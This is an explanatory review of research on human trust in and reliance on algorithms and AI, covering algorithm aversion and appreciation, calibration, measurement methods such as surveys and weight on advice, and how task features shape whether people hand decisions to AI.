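# Trust in AI decisions by task, and how well it fits the AI's reliability

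## What algorithm aversion, algorithm appreciation and calibrated trust mean

Algorithm aversion is a preference for a human's judgment over an algorithm's when the algorithm is at least as accurate. People show algorithm appreciation when they give the same advice more weight if they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. Both terms come from decision science, the study of how people judge and choose. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to bet on it, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people moved their estimates further towards numerical advice when its label named an algorithm as the source.

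Some experiments found that people shun algorithms that outperform them, and others found that people prefer algorithmic advice to human advice. Both findings can hold because the experiments tested different things. The first set had people choose between forecasters after seeing errors, while the second kept the advice identical and changed only its stated source. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 experiments who had seen no forecasts chose the model more often than the human. They add that later papers have cited that work as proof of a general distrust of algorithms, although it made no such claim. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026) treats both patterns as real in its literature summary and notes that each varies with the type of task.

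Calling a response algorithm aversion or algorithm appreciation doesn't establish whether it is justified. Aversion is defined partly by a comparison of accuracy, so it reduces accuracy whenever the algorithm is strictly better. Appreciation is defined without that comparison, and giving extra weight to an algorithm's advice helps if the advice is good and hurts if it is bad. A third term, calibrated trust, does include a standard for judging the response, because it means trust whose level matches how reliable the AI is on the task in question.

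### Why accuracy came first

Algorithm aversion is puzzling only if the algorithm predicts better than the person, and the evidence that it does long predates today's AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book about predicting how a patient, student or prisoner will turn out from a file of test scores, life history and interview notes. An expert can weigh the facts mentally (clinical prediction), or a fixed formula can combine them (statistical or mechanical prediction). *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that about 20 studies comparing the two methods were available in 1954, and that the formula equalled or beat the expert in every one. Meehl had originally scored one study for the clinicians, but its statistics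 were inflated and it should have counted as a tie.

The earliest comparison dates from 1928, when the sociologist Burgess counted, for each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, how many of 21 recorded facts experts thought favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this tally at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. Unlike the tally, they also left a sizable share of cases undecided. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted first-year grades after an interview, a personality inventory and an eight-page form, while an equation predicted them from only an aptitude score and high school grades. The counsellors were as accurate as the equation for women but less accurate for men.

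In 1979 the psychologist Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that even a very simple formula can predict better than human judges. A linear model multiplies each fact by a weight and adds up the results. Statisticians normally compute the weights that best fit past cases, but Dawes gave every fact the same weight. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology applicants correlated .19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. A model with fitted weights for test scores, grades and the selectivity of the applicant's college reached .38, and equal weights on the same three facts reached .48. The committee's figure is only a rough estimate because it rests on 23 of the 111 students, but equal weights also beat the average judge in all four of the other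 comparisons Dawes presented with it.

Dawes's explanation is that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining the information. In a study by Einhorn, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity of each case. Their severity ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula that combined their codings did.

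A correlation of .48 is still low, and one dean dismissed a similar advantage with the words "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that a weak prediction is better than a weaker one, and that nobody had shown the rest of the variation to be predictable at all. This is a sound argument for choosing the formula, but it doesn't show how much to believe the formula, which can beat every available expert and still be wrong much of the time.

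*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, that covers 136 comparisons of predictions by experts and by formulas in human health and behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in the rest people did about as well or better. In an earlier tally of the same 136 studies, Grove and Meehl counted 64 in which the formula was more accurate, 64 in which the two were about equal and 8 in which the expert was more accurate. They counted a difference only if it was at least roughly as large as 60% of cases right against 50%.

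Algorithms outperform people on average, but in many comparisons the two tie. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favor because it is cheaper and because, in most of the studies, the expert had extra information and still did no better. That seems fair for this kind of prediction. However, they left out some comparisons in which experts could decline to judge a case, as experts often can at work.

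These findings concern statistical rules: point tallies, regression equations, actuarial tables, and a few of the pattern-recognition programs of the time. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) gives a modern justification of Meehl's result and states its conditions. The possible outcomes must be few, the data must be machine-readable, and success must be judged on average over many cases. Parole decisions and college grades meet these conditions. A question to a chatbot about a dispute with a landlord does not meet the first, and a patient facing one grave choice may not accept the third. The older literature therefore doesn't establish whether a present-day AI outperforms a person on a particular task, so somebody has to measure performance on that task.

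People have resisted algorithms for about as long as there has been evidence that algorithms can outperform experts. Dawes describes a formula for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis that no known clinician had beaten. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor tried the formula but dropped it, saying it made obvious errors. It may have, but clinicians made errors too, and the sensible test was whether the formula made more than they did.

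### Trust, reliance and reliability

The hospital's decision mixes several things that need separate names. Reliability is how often, and how consistently, the AI is right on a defined set of cases. Trust is a person's belief or feeling that the AI will do a task well, which researchers usually measure by asking people. Reliance is whether the person then follows the AI's output, partly follows it or rejects it. Deference is one form of reliance, in which a person adopts an answer because it is the AI's, without settling the question independently.

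Much of this vocabulary comes from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms. They used a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on human performance. In 2004 Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, connected misuse and disuse to trust, which they define as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See also describe disuse in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers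 and lost much of the benefit. In their account, appropriate reliance depends in part on trust that matches what the machine can do.

Lee and See call that match calibration, and add two other qualities, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the machine's capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the whole system. It matters most when comparing tasks. Suppose an AI is right 95% of the time on one task and 55% on another. A person who trusts it at 75% on both trusts it too little on the first and too much on the second, even though 75% is the average of the two.

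Trust also influences reliance but does not determine it. Lee and See observe that an operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note the reverse case in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, where someone distrusts a system but has to use it anyway.

Over-reliance means following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting its advice when it is right. Researchers differ on which cases to count. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. It measures over-reliance as the share of the AI's wrong answers that the person switched to, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that the person did not switch to. Raees and Papangelis describe an older convention that counts every case, so a person who made the same mistake as the AI before seeing its advice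 is also said to have over-relied. That label seems unjustified, because the advice did not change the person's answer. Since the conventions differ, over-reliance rates from two studies may not be comparable.

### The right level and the right cases

A person's overall level of trust can match an AI's reliability even if they follow the AI on the wrong occasions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right two-thirds of the time. Suppose the AI answers nine yes-or-no questions, getting six right and three wrong, and a person follows it on six and overrides it on three.

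| Which three answers the person overrides | AI's right answers followed | AI's wrong answers followed | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three wrong ones | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 9 of 9 |
| Two right ones and one wrong one | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 5 of 9 |
| Three right ones | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 9 |

In every row, the person follows the AI exactly as often as it is right, but the results range from all correct to one in three correct. No other rate of following the AI allows a wider range.

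The middle row shows the average result for a person who overrides the AI at random. Five out of nine is worse than the six out of nine that the AI scores alone, so a person who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones would do better here to follow it every time. Calibrated trust means correctly believing that the AI is right two times in three, not following it two times in three. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists several signs that reliance may be excessive, including an acceptance rate higher than the system's accuracy. By that test, a person who accepts all nine answers relies too much on the AI, yet overriding it at random would lower their score. A more useful sign on the list is accepting wrong suggestions at a higher rate than right ones, as in the bottom row.

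Selective reliance means following an AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The top row shows it in full, and the middle row shows none, since the person there accepts two-thirds of the right answers and two-thirds of the wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis consider reliance appropriate when people can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference, so merely complying with an accurate system does not count. This is a sound ideal, but it can be too much to expect of users. On some tasks, checking an answer takes as much skill as finding it, and a person who cannot check has only the AI's overall record to go on.

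### The order of the work

A clinic might use software that sorts photographs of moles into those a doctor should see and those that can wait. To judge whether staff trust fits the software's performance, the clinic must first find out what staff believe about the software and, separately, how they use its results. It must then find out their reasons. A nurse who thinks the software is inaccurate and a nurse who objects to a machine deciding at all may both ignore it, but accuracy figures are relevant only to the first nurse's objection.

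Next, the clinic measures the software's reliability, preferably on its own patients, and compares it with the staff's unaided record on the same photographs. Any gap between the software's measured reliability and what the staff believe it to be is a misfit in the level of trust. The clinic must also check whether trust changes when staff see the software fail or succeed, and whether they override it more often when it is wrong. It cannot choose a remedy until it knows this, because raising everyone's confidence does not help a team that follows the software in the wrong cases. Finally, the clinic sets a rule for how far to defer to the software and a date for revising that rule, because the next version may be better at only some kinds of mole.

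## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers measure how people respond to AI by asking survey questions, posing hypothetical choices, offering choices with money at stake, or recording how much people change their answers after seeing an AI's advice. These methods can give different results even for the same people, so a claim that people trust or distrust AI is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

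### Survey questions

Surveys are the only practical way to find out what a whole population thinks. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% used chatbots, 24% used them daily, and 60% read the AI summaries above search results. Yet 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, while 16% expected a positive one, and 63% thought it was advancing too quickly. Adults under 30 were more pessimistic than older adults, although younger people use AI more.

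These answers do not contradict each other, because a person can expect AI to harm society and still believe that a chatbot will convert ounces to grams correctly. So a question about the next 20 years doesn't measure trust in an AI on a particular task. Pew's questions about personal benefit come closer to measuring it. In those, 30% of adults thought chatbots helped their productivity and 5% thought chatbots hurt it.

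In a July 2026 survey described in Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 5,154 US adults said who should decide whom to hire, lend to, admit to college, release on parole or treat first. For each decision, fewer than one in ten would let AI decide unsupervised, and about half (45% to 54%) wanted it kept out. Of those surveyed, 72% had used a major AI tool and 27% used AI every day, and 48% of the daily users said they were worried about it. Wanting AI kept out of parole hearings could reflect either doubt about its accuracy or an objection to machines deciding.

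People can also misjudge themselves in self-reports. Among daily users in the Rutgers survey, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked to judge whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 49% right on average, about what they would get by guessing.

Wording and sampling affect the numbers too. Pew's 49% and Rutgers' 72% both describe AI use, but Pew asked about chatbots, while Rutgers asked about AI tools five months later. Pew recruits its panel at random, whereas Rutgers used a nonprobability sample from a market research company and weighted the answers to match the population on age, education, internet use and other traits. Even after this weighting, people who take online surveys may use AI more than others do. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excludes polls from panels that anyone can join, because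 such polls can be badly biased. In one of them, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's panel.

Roser compared five surveys with random samples. In a Pew survey that offered a middle answer, 37% of people chose it and 9% were more excited than concerned about AI. In a Quinnipiac poll on whether AI would do more harm or more good, 34% chose good. The share of people with positive views therefore depends heavily on the question, although negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

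Researchers usually measure trust in experiments with a scale, a set of statements that people rate from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared scores on a trust scale with how much people followed an AI's recommendations. The correlation was .425, so the scale accounted for about 18% of the variation in following advice. People with lower scores also made more use of the underlying evidence. One participant explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." After checking, such a person may follow the AI as often as someone who trusts it.

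Ratings on a trust scale also cannot be compared directly with reliability. A rating of 5 out of 7 cannot be called too high or too low for software that is right 90% of the time, because the two numbers have no common unit. A clinic could instead ask a nurse how many of 100 mole photographs the software will sort correctly, then compare the answer with the actual number.

### Hypothetical choices

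Researchers can also describe a situation and ask which adviser a person would choose. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) asked 211 British adults to imagine investing a tenth of their monthly income with the help of either a human expert or an algorithm. They varied the expected profit of each (3% or 21%) and whether the investor kept the final say. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average answer was 3.75, too close to the midpoint of 4 to show a preference for either. Individual answers varied widely. Across the paper's three experiments, both profit and control influenced the choice.

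Schaap and colleagues gave people the same kinds of information about the human adviser and the algorithm. They point out that many earlier studies did not, and that some of the apparent aversion to algorithms may have come from descriptions that favoured the human. Sunstein and Reisch (2023), in *Do People Like Algorithms?*, found that people divided about equally when offered "a human" or "an algorithm" with no details, but a very brief account of the data behind the algorithm shifted preferences strongly towards it. Without details, people have to imagine the two advisers, and their answers depend on what they imagine.

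Hypothetical choices also have no real consequences for the people making them. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024), a review in a law journal, cites work by Logg and Schlund in which people used algorithmic advice more consistently in real judgments than in hypothetical ones. It is unclear whether this holds for all kinds of decisions. Researchers studying decisions about surgery or parole often have no ethical alternative to hypothetical questions, so the evidence on resistance to AI is likely to be weakest for the highest-stakes decisions.

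### Choices with money at stake

Paying people for accuracy gives them a reason to choose the adviser they think is better. Logg and colleagues did this in their Experiment 3, in which 403 participants estimated where a US state ranked in number of airline passengers. Before seeing any information about the state, each participant chose which estimate would determine a bonus of up to a dollar. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's, and when the alternative was their own, 66% did.

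This measure is harder to fake than a survey answer, but it is coarse, because someone who thinks the algorithm is slightly better makes the same choice as someone who thinks it is far better. An all-or-nothing measure can miss an effect. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), AI assistants that had always been right shifted people's confidence more than assistants that had been right half the time, but the difference in how many people changed their answers was not statistically significant. A dollar is also a small stake, so even paid choices may be a poor guide to what a patient or a loan officer would do.

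### Weight on advice

The judge–adviser experiment allows a finer measure. A person (the judge) gives a first answer, receives advice, and answers again. The researcher then calculates how much of the distance to the advice the person moved:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Weight on advice measures how far a person moves from a first guess toward the advice. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely. Suppose someone guesses from a photograph that a man weighs 150 lb, hears an estimate of 163 lb, and changes the guess to 156 lb. The person has moved 6 of a possible 13 lb, so the weight on advice is 6/13, or 0.46.

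Logg and colleagues used this photograph task in their Experiment 1A. All 202 participants received the same advice, 163 lb, which was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study. The man weighed 164 lb. Half the participants were told that an algorithm had calculated the advice from earlier participants' estimates, and half that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true. The average weight on advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. Participants' confidence in their answers also rose more after the algorithm's advice.

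The researchers repeated the test on tasks that seem less suited to calculation. In Experiment 1B, people forecast the positions of ten songs on the Billboard chart. In Experiment 1C, they read a description of a man or woman and predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable that person would find a possible date. Experiment 2 used the photograph again, with one other participant as the human adviser.

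| Task in Logg and colleagues' experiments | Human source named on the label | Weight with algorithm label | Weight with human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight (1A) | Average of earlier participants | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Song rankings (1B) | 275 other participants | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Romantic attraction (1C) | 48 people | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A man's weight (2) | One other participant | 0.50 | 0.35 |

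Experts did not expect this result. In Experiment 1D, 119 researchers saw the materials from the attraction experiment and predicted its results for a chance at a $100 prize. They were recruited largely through the mailing list of a society for research on judgment and decision making. On average, they predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. Graduate students and senior researchers made the same mistake.

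Experiment 4 compared 301 lay people with 70 US national security professionals, who make forecasts more often in their jobs. Both groups estimated the man's weight and forecast three events: whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and whether Britain would formally start leaving the European Union before July 2017. Lay people gave more weight to the algorithm, while the professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate with human advice, but the lay people's were more accurate with algorithmic advice.

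Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the algorithm made the professionals less accurate. That is plausible, but the comparison rests on only three events, and the advice on one of them was poor. It gave sanctions a 12% chance, and they were imposed on 29 December. The groups also differed in ways other than expertise. For instance, all but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the lay sample.

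Weight on advice has technical problems as well. If the first answer equals the advice, the formula divides by zero. If the two are close, a small change can produce an extreme value. For example, someone who guesses 162 lb, hears 163 and then says 165 gets a weight of 3. Logg and colleagues therefore counted every value above 1 as 1 and every value below 0 as 0. This stops a few odd answers from dominating the average, but it treats people who moved away from the advice as if they had ignored it.

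Very different behaviour can produce the same average, too. A weight of 0.45 could mean that everyone moved nearly halfway toward the advice, or that almost half of the people adopted it and the rest ignored it. The average also doesn't show whether people follow good advice more than bad, which researchers can test only by including some wrong advice.

### Compared with whom?

Whether people appear to favour or resist algorithms depends partly on the alternative. In the airline experiment, 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant's estimate, but only 66% chose it over their own. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm, but people rated their own estimates above another participant's, so the difference reflects their opinion of themselves more than their opinion of algorithms. Logg and colleagues suggest that the same self-regard inflated some earlier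 findings of aversion, because those experiments often had people choose between an algorithm and their own judgment.

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* reports that studies tend to find aversion to algorithms when they describe the human alternative as an expert, and appreciation when the human is someone chosen at random. Preferring the expert is not necessarily a mistake. In research on bail decisions cited in the review, an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges, but the best 10% outperformed the algorithm. If a study asks only about "a judge", participants may imagine one from either group.

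How much weight advice deserves depends on how many people's guesses it draws on. If two people are equally good at guessing, each should normally meet the other's guess halfway, giving it a weight of 0.5. An average of 314 people's guesses deserves a weight of almost 1, since one's own guess is just one among 315. Logg and colleagues tested this with 671 participants. Some received the guess of one person drawn from a pool of 314, and others received an algorithm's estimate based on all 314. People gave the single person a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm 0.34, which shows algorithm appreciation. But they fell short of the ideal weight by 0.66 for the algorithm and only 0.26 for the person, so they also underused the algorithm more than they underused each other.

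For a practical decision, the right comparison is between the AI and whoever would otherwise do the task. If a clinic's alternative to the software is a dermatologist, knowing that its nurses prefer the software to a stranger's guess is of little use.

### When words and behaviour differ

Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used advice from that source. In later geopolitical forecasting experiments, reported in *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), people chose an adviser before revising their forecasts. They tended to choose a human–algorithm hybrid when one was available. But they revised their forecasts in much the same way whichever adviser they chose, and having the hybrid available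 did not make them more accurate.

The choice of measure can make two lines of research appear to disagree. Some forecasting studies found that people turn away from algorithms after seeing how forecasts turned out, and others found the opposite. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, noticed that the two groups of studies used different tasks and different measures. One group asked people which forecast they preferred, while the other recorded how people used advice. When Harvey and De Baets asked for preferences on the type of task used in the advice studies, the findings no longer conflicted.

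Ratings can differ from behaviour within a single conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with a chatbot, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot as much more trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, a large difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. But the differences in average donations were not statistically significant: £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice.

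The result shows that a large gap in trust ratings can exist without a detectable gap in what people do with their money, but it doesn't prove that trust has no effect on behaviour. When the advisers suggested an amount, both kinds suggested about £36, so greater trust in the chatbot could have shown only in how far people moved towards that figure. A donation also has no correct answer, and people may not want to hand such a choice to any adviser.

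In other cases people use AI more than they say they would prefer to. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, gave people short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or finding a spelling error, with a chatbot available below the answer box. A separate group saw the tasks and said whether they would prefer to do them alone or with AI. They chose AI for 33% of tasks, but the people doing the tasks used it for 47%. On the easier versions, the figures were 20% and 38%.

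Yu and colleagues interpret this as people underestimating their own AI use. Because the people surveyed were not the ones whose behavior was observed, the experiment can't show that any individual was mistaken. The question also asked what people would prefer, and someone who prefers to work alone may still expect to use AI. Still, the gap is large enough to cast doubt on using surveys to measure how often people will turn to AI.

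Frequent use of AI doesn't necessarily mean that people have great trust in its accuracy. They may also use it because they expect it to save time. In a second study by Yu and colleagues, people expected AI to save them about 56 seconds per task, but the measured saving was 7.5 seconds and could have been due to chance. On the easy versions of the tasks, people took 10 seconds longer with AI, partly because they had to write a prompt. Habit also seems to affect use. In a third study, people who had just been required to use AI chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had been required to work alone.

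Yu and colleagues counted a single prompt as use, even if the person only wanted to check an answer or ignored the reply. Usage figures are therefore a poor measure of whether people follow the AI. Judge–adviser experiments usually give people advice without their asking, so they don't show whether people would have looked for it. The forecasting game in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) measures seeking advice and following it separately. In one part, advice appears automatically and the researchers record how far players revise their forecasts. In another, players must enter a code within a time limit to get advice from a personal AI, which shows whether they want it enough to make the effort.

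## Which tasks people will hand to an AI

People who let software choose their route to work may still refuse its advice on whom to date. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by features of the task: whether it seems objective, how difficult it is, how predictable its outcome is, and how much depends on getting it right. The broadest account, which draws on 163 studies, instead explains them by whether people think the AI is more capable than a human and whether they think the task calls for personal treatment.

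### Objective and subjective tasks

*Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) reports that people trust and use algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective than for tasks that seem objective. It defines a subjective task as one that is open to interpretation and based on opinion or intuition, and an objective task as one that involves measurable facts. The finding comes from four online lab studies with more than 1,400 participants and two field studies with more than 56,000.

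In the first field study, the researchers placed four advertisements on Facebook, two for dating advice and two for financial advice. In each pair, one advertisement named a human as the adviser and the other named an algorithm. *Let the Machine Decide* (2019), the researchers' summary for marketers, reports that 2.1% of people clicked on the human's advertisement for dating advice and 0.5% clicked on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the figures were 1.8% and 1.6%, which the researchers treat as no difference.

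A click shows interest in the advice, not reliance on it, since nobody who clicked had yet received any. Dating and investing also differ in many ways besides objectivity. Facebook's software decides which users see which advertisement, so the four audiences may have differed too.

The dating result also seems to conflict with the romantic attraction experiment by Logg and colleagues, in which people gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from other people. But Logg's participants already had the advice and were predicting a stranger's feelings, while the Facebook users were deciding whether to seek advice about their own love lives. People may accept an algorithm's estimate of what a stranger will like and still doubt that it can predict what they will like themselves.

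Tests that change only the description of a task provide better evidence. In the second field study, both advertisements offered dating advice from an algorithm. One just mentioned the algorithm. More people clicked on the other, which told readers that "using objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date", according to Boston University's 2020 summary of the research.

In one of the lab experiments, an algorithm predicted a stock index. Some participants read that stock prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that feelings and intuition drive them. Reliance on the algorithm averaged 0.41 with the objective description and 0.22 with the subjective one. The gap almost disappeared, with averages of 0.40 and 0.36, among participants who had also read that algorithms can create art and music and understand emotions.

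A sentence or two can therefore change how objective a task seems, and so how much people rely on the algorithm, even though its accuracy stays the same. A company may gain users by rewriting its advertisement without improving its product. Castelo and colleagues also warn that proof of better performance may not persuade people when a task seems subjective. That reaction may be reasonable, because a dating service can count how many of its matches led to a second date, but a user may be looking for something that this count doesn't measure.

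More recent evidence suggests that subjectivity alone does not always put people off algorithms. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) asked participants to evaluate answers to objective and subjective economic questions, and varied what they were told about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. The participants did not systematically favour the human answers. Subjective economic questions need not be about the reader's own life, so the resistance to algorithmic dating advice may have more to do with how personal the subject is than with how subjective it is.

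### Difficult tasks

People take more advice from any source when a question is hard. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) tested whether difficulty also moves people from human towards algorithmic advice. They ran three experiments with 1,500 participants in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. In these judge–adviser experiments, participants guessed how many people were in a photograph and received advice labelled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct count.

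In the first experiment, people gave the crowd's advice 0.13 more weight on hard photographs than on easy ones. The increase was 0.036 larger for the algorithm's advice, and this difference was almost the same in the second and third experiments (0.038 and 0.037). The effect is unusually consistent but small. Difficulty mainly made people give more weight to advice from either source.

The labels mattered on easy photographs too, though less reliably. In the first experiment, participants gave the algorithm's advice about 0.11 more weight than the crowd's on these photographs. In the second, where each participant saw both labels, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

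Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier work disagrees with theirs. Logg and colleagues had found that difficulty made no difference to algorithm appreciation, and another team had found that people relied on algorithms less as tasks became harder. Bogert and colleagues explain the difference by their stronger and more precise control of difficulty. Their choice of a counting task could also be responsible, since most people expect a machine to count well.

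Relying on an AI more when a task is hard makes sense only if the difficulty affects the AI less than it affects the person. A blurred photograph of a mole, for example, may be as hard for the software as it is for a nurse. The first two experiments met this condition by design, because the advice was perfect for both easy and hard photographs. In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. People gave this bad advice less weight, by about 0.11 when it came from the crowd and by more than 0.14 when it came from the algorithm.

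Participants in the first experiment who received algorithmic advice also grew more confident in their own first guesses and spent less time on later photographs. Those first guesses were no more accurate than other people's.

### Unpredictable outcomes

*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) reports that, across nine studies, people were less likely to use even the best possible algorithm when outcomes were less predictable. No method can perfectly predict next year's sales, for example, whereas a crowd in a photograph has an exact count, however hard it is to get.

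Their explanation is that each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before it. An increase in error from 0 to 10 feels much more serious than an increase from 20 to 30, which hardly seems to matter. People who feel this way will take a chance on a method that is sometimes exactly right, even if its other answers are far off.

Suppose an algorithm always misses a sales figure by 10 units, while an expert is exactly right half the time and misses by 24 the other half. The expert's average error is 12, so the algorithm is better on average. But if a person's disappointment equals the square root of the error, their average disappointment is √10, or about 3.2, with the algorithm and half of √24, or about 2.4, with the expert, so they will choose the expert.

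If sales were easier to predict, the algorithm might always miss by 1, and the expert might miss by 6 half the time. The average penalty would then be 1 for the algorithm and about 1.2 for the expert, so the same person would choose the algorithm. People can therefore accept algorithms in predictable fields and reject them in unpredictable ones without changing their attitude to error.

Dietvorst and Bharti also found that people choose the method that seems more likely to give a near-perfect answer. This is a good policy in a competition that rewards only exact answers, but a poor one in a warehouse or a hospital, where large errors usually do the most damage. The same preference may have influenced the dean who dismissed Dawes's better formula because its predictions were still weak.

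### High stakes

Castelo and colleagues report that people seem less willing to trust and rely on algorithms when the consequences are greater, as in diagnosing or treating a disease. Surveys show a similar pattern. In the Rutgers survey, 34% of US adults would let AI assist with hiring decisions but not make them, and 26% said the same about parole decisions.

This is weak evidence about the effect of stakes, because parole and hiring differ in other ways. A parole decision involves punishment and public safety, and some people object to machines making moral decisions, however accurate the machines are. A cleaner test would keep the task the same and change only how serious an error would be. For example, people could ask an app for the quickest route to either a picnic or an emergency room.

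High stakes alone are not a reason to choose the less accurate option. If an AI makes 5 errors in 100 cases and a doctor makes 8, using the AI prevents 3 errors, and refusing it does more harm as each error becomes more serious. High stakes do justify stronger evidence that these figures are correct and more spending on having someone check the result, so a cautious patient can consistently ask for both.

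### Capability and personalization

Qin and colleagues tried to reconcile the conflicting studies in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI to humans only when they see the AI as more capable than humans at the task and see personalization, meaning treatment fitted to the individual, as unnecessary. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) lists fraud detection and sorting large datasets as tasks that meet both conditions. Therapy, job interviews and medical diagnoses do not, because people feel that a human can better recognise their particular circumstances.

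The results fit the proposal. Where both conditions held, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). In all other cases, they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63). If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time when both conditions held, and about 36% of the time otherwise.

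Qin and colleagues count any preference for humans over AI as aversion, whether or not the AI is more accurate, so some of the preference behind the figure of 0.50 may have been justified.

The supplement to the meta-analysis divides the tasks more finely. The table shows its results with tasks split at the median rating on each dimension. Positive numbers mean that people preferred AI.

| Rating of the task | Average preference | 95% confidence interval | Range expected to contain 80% of new studies |
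|---|---|---|---|
| Higher AI capability, less need for personalization | 0.20 | 0.09 to 0.30 | −0.26 to 0.66 |
| Higher AI capability, more need for personalization | −0.36 | −0.53 to −0.20 | −0.88 to 0.15 |
| Lower AI capability, more need for personalization | −0.40 | −0.59 to −0.22 | −1.15 to 0.35 |
| Lower AI capability, less need for personalization | −0.70 | −0.99 to −0.41 | −1.87 to 0.46 |

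Only the first row is positive, as the framework requires. But personalization seems to matter only for tasks where people rate AI as capable. For tasks with lower capability ratings, people resisted AI no more when the task called for personal treatment, and the average in the table was less negative. When the researchers removed eight outliers, those two averages moved closer together, to −0.36 and −0.47. Perhaps people who think an AI is bad at a task don't need another reason to reject it.

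The last column of the table matters most for predicting how people will respond to one particular system. Even for a task that meets both conditions, roughly three in ten new studies would find that people prefer the human, given the average of 0.20 and the spread reported in the supplement. The framework describes averages over many tasks well, but a clinic should still ask its own staff about the system it is considering.

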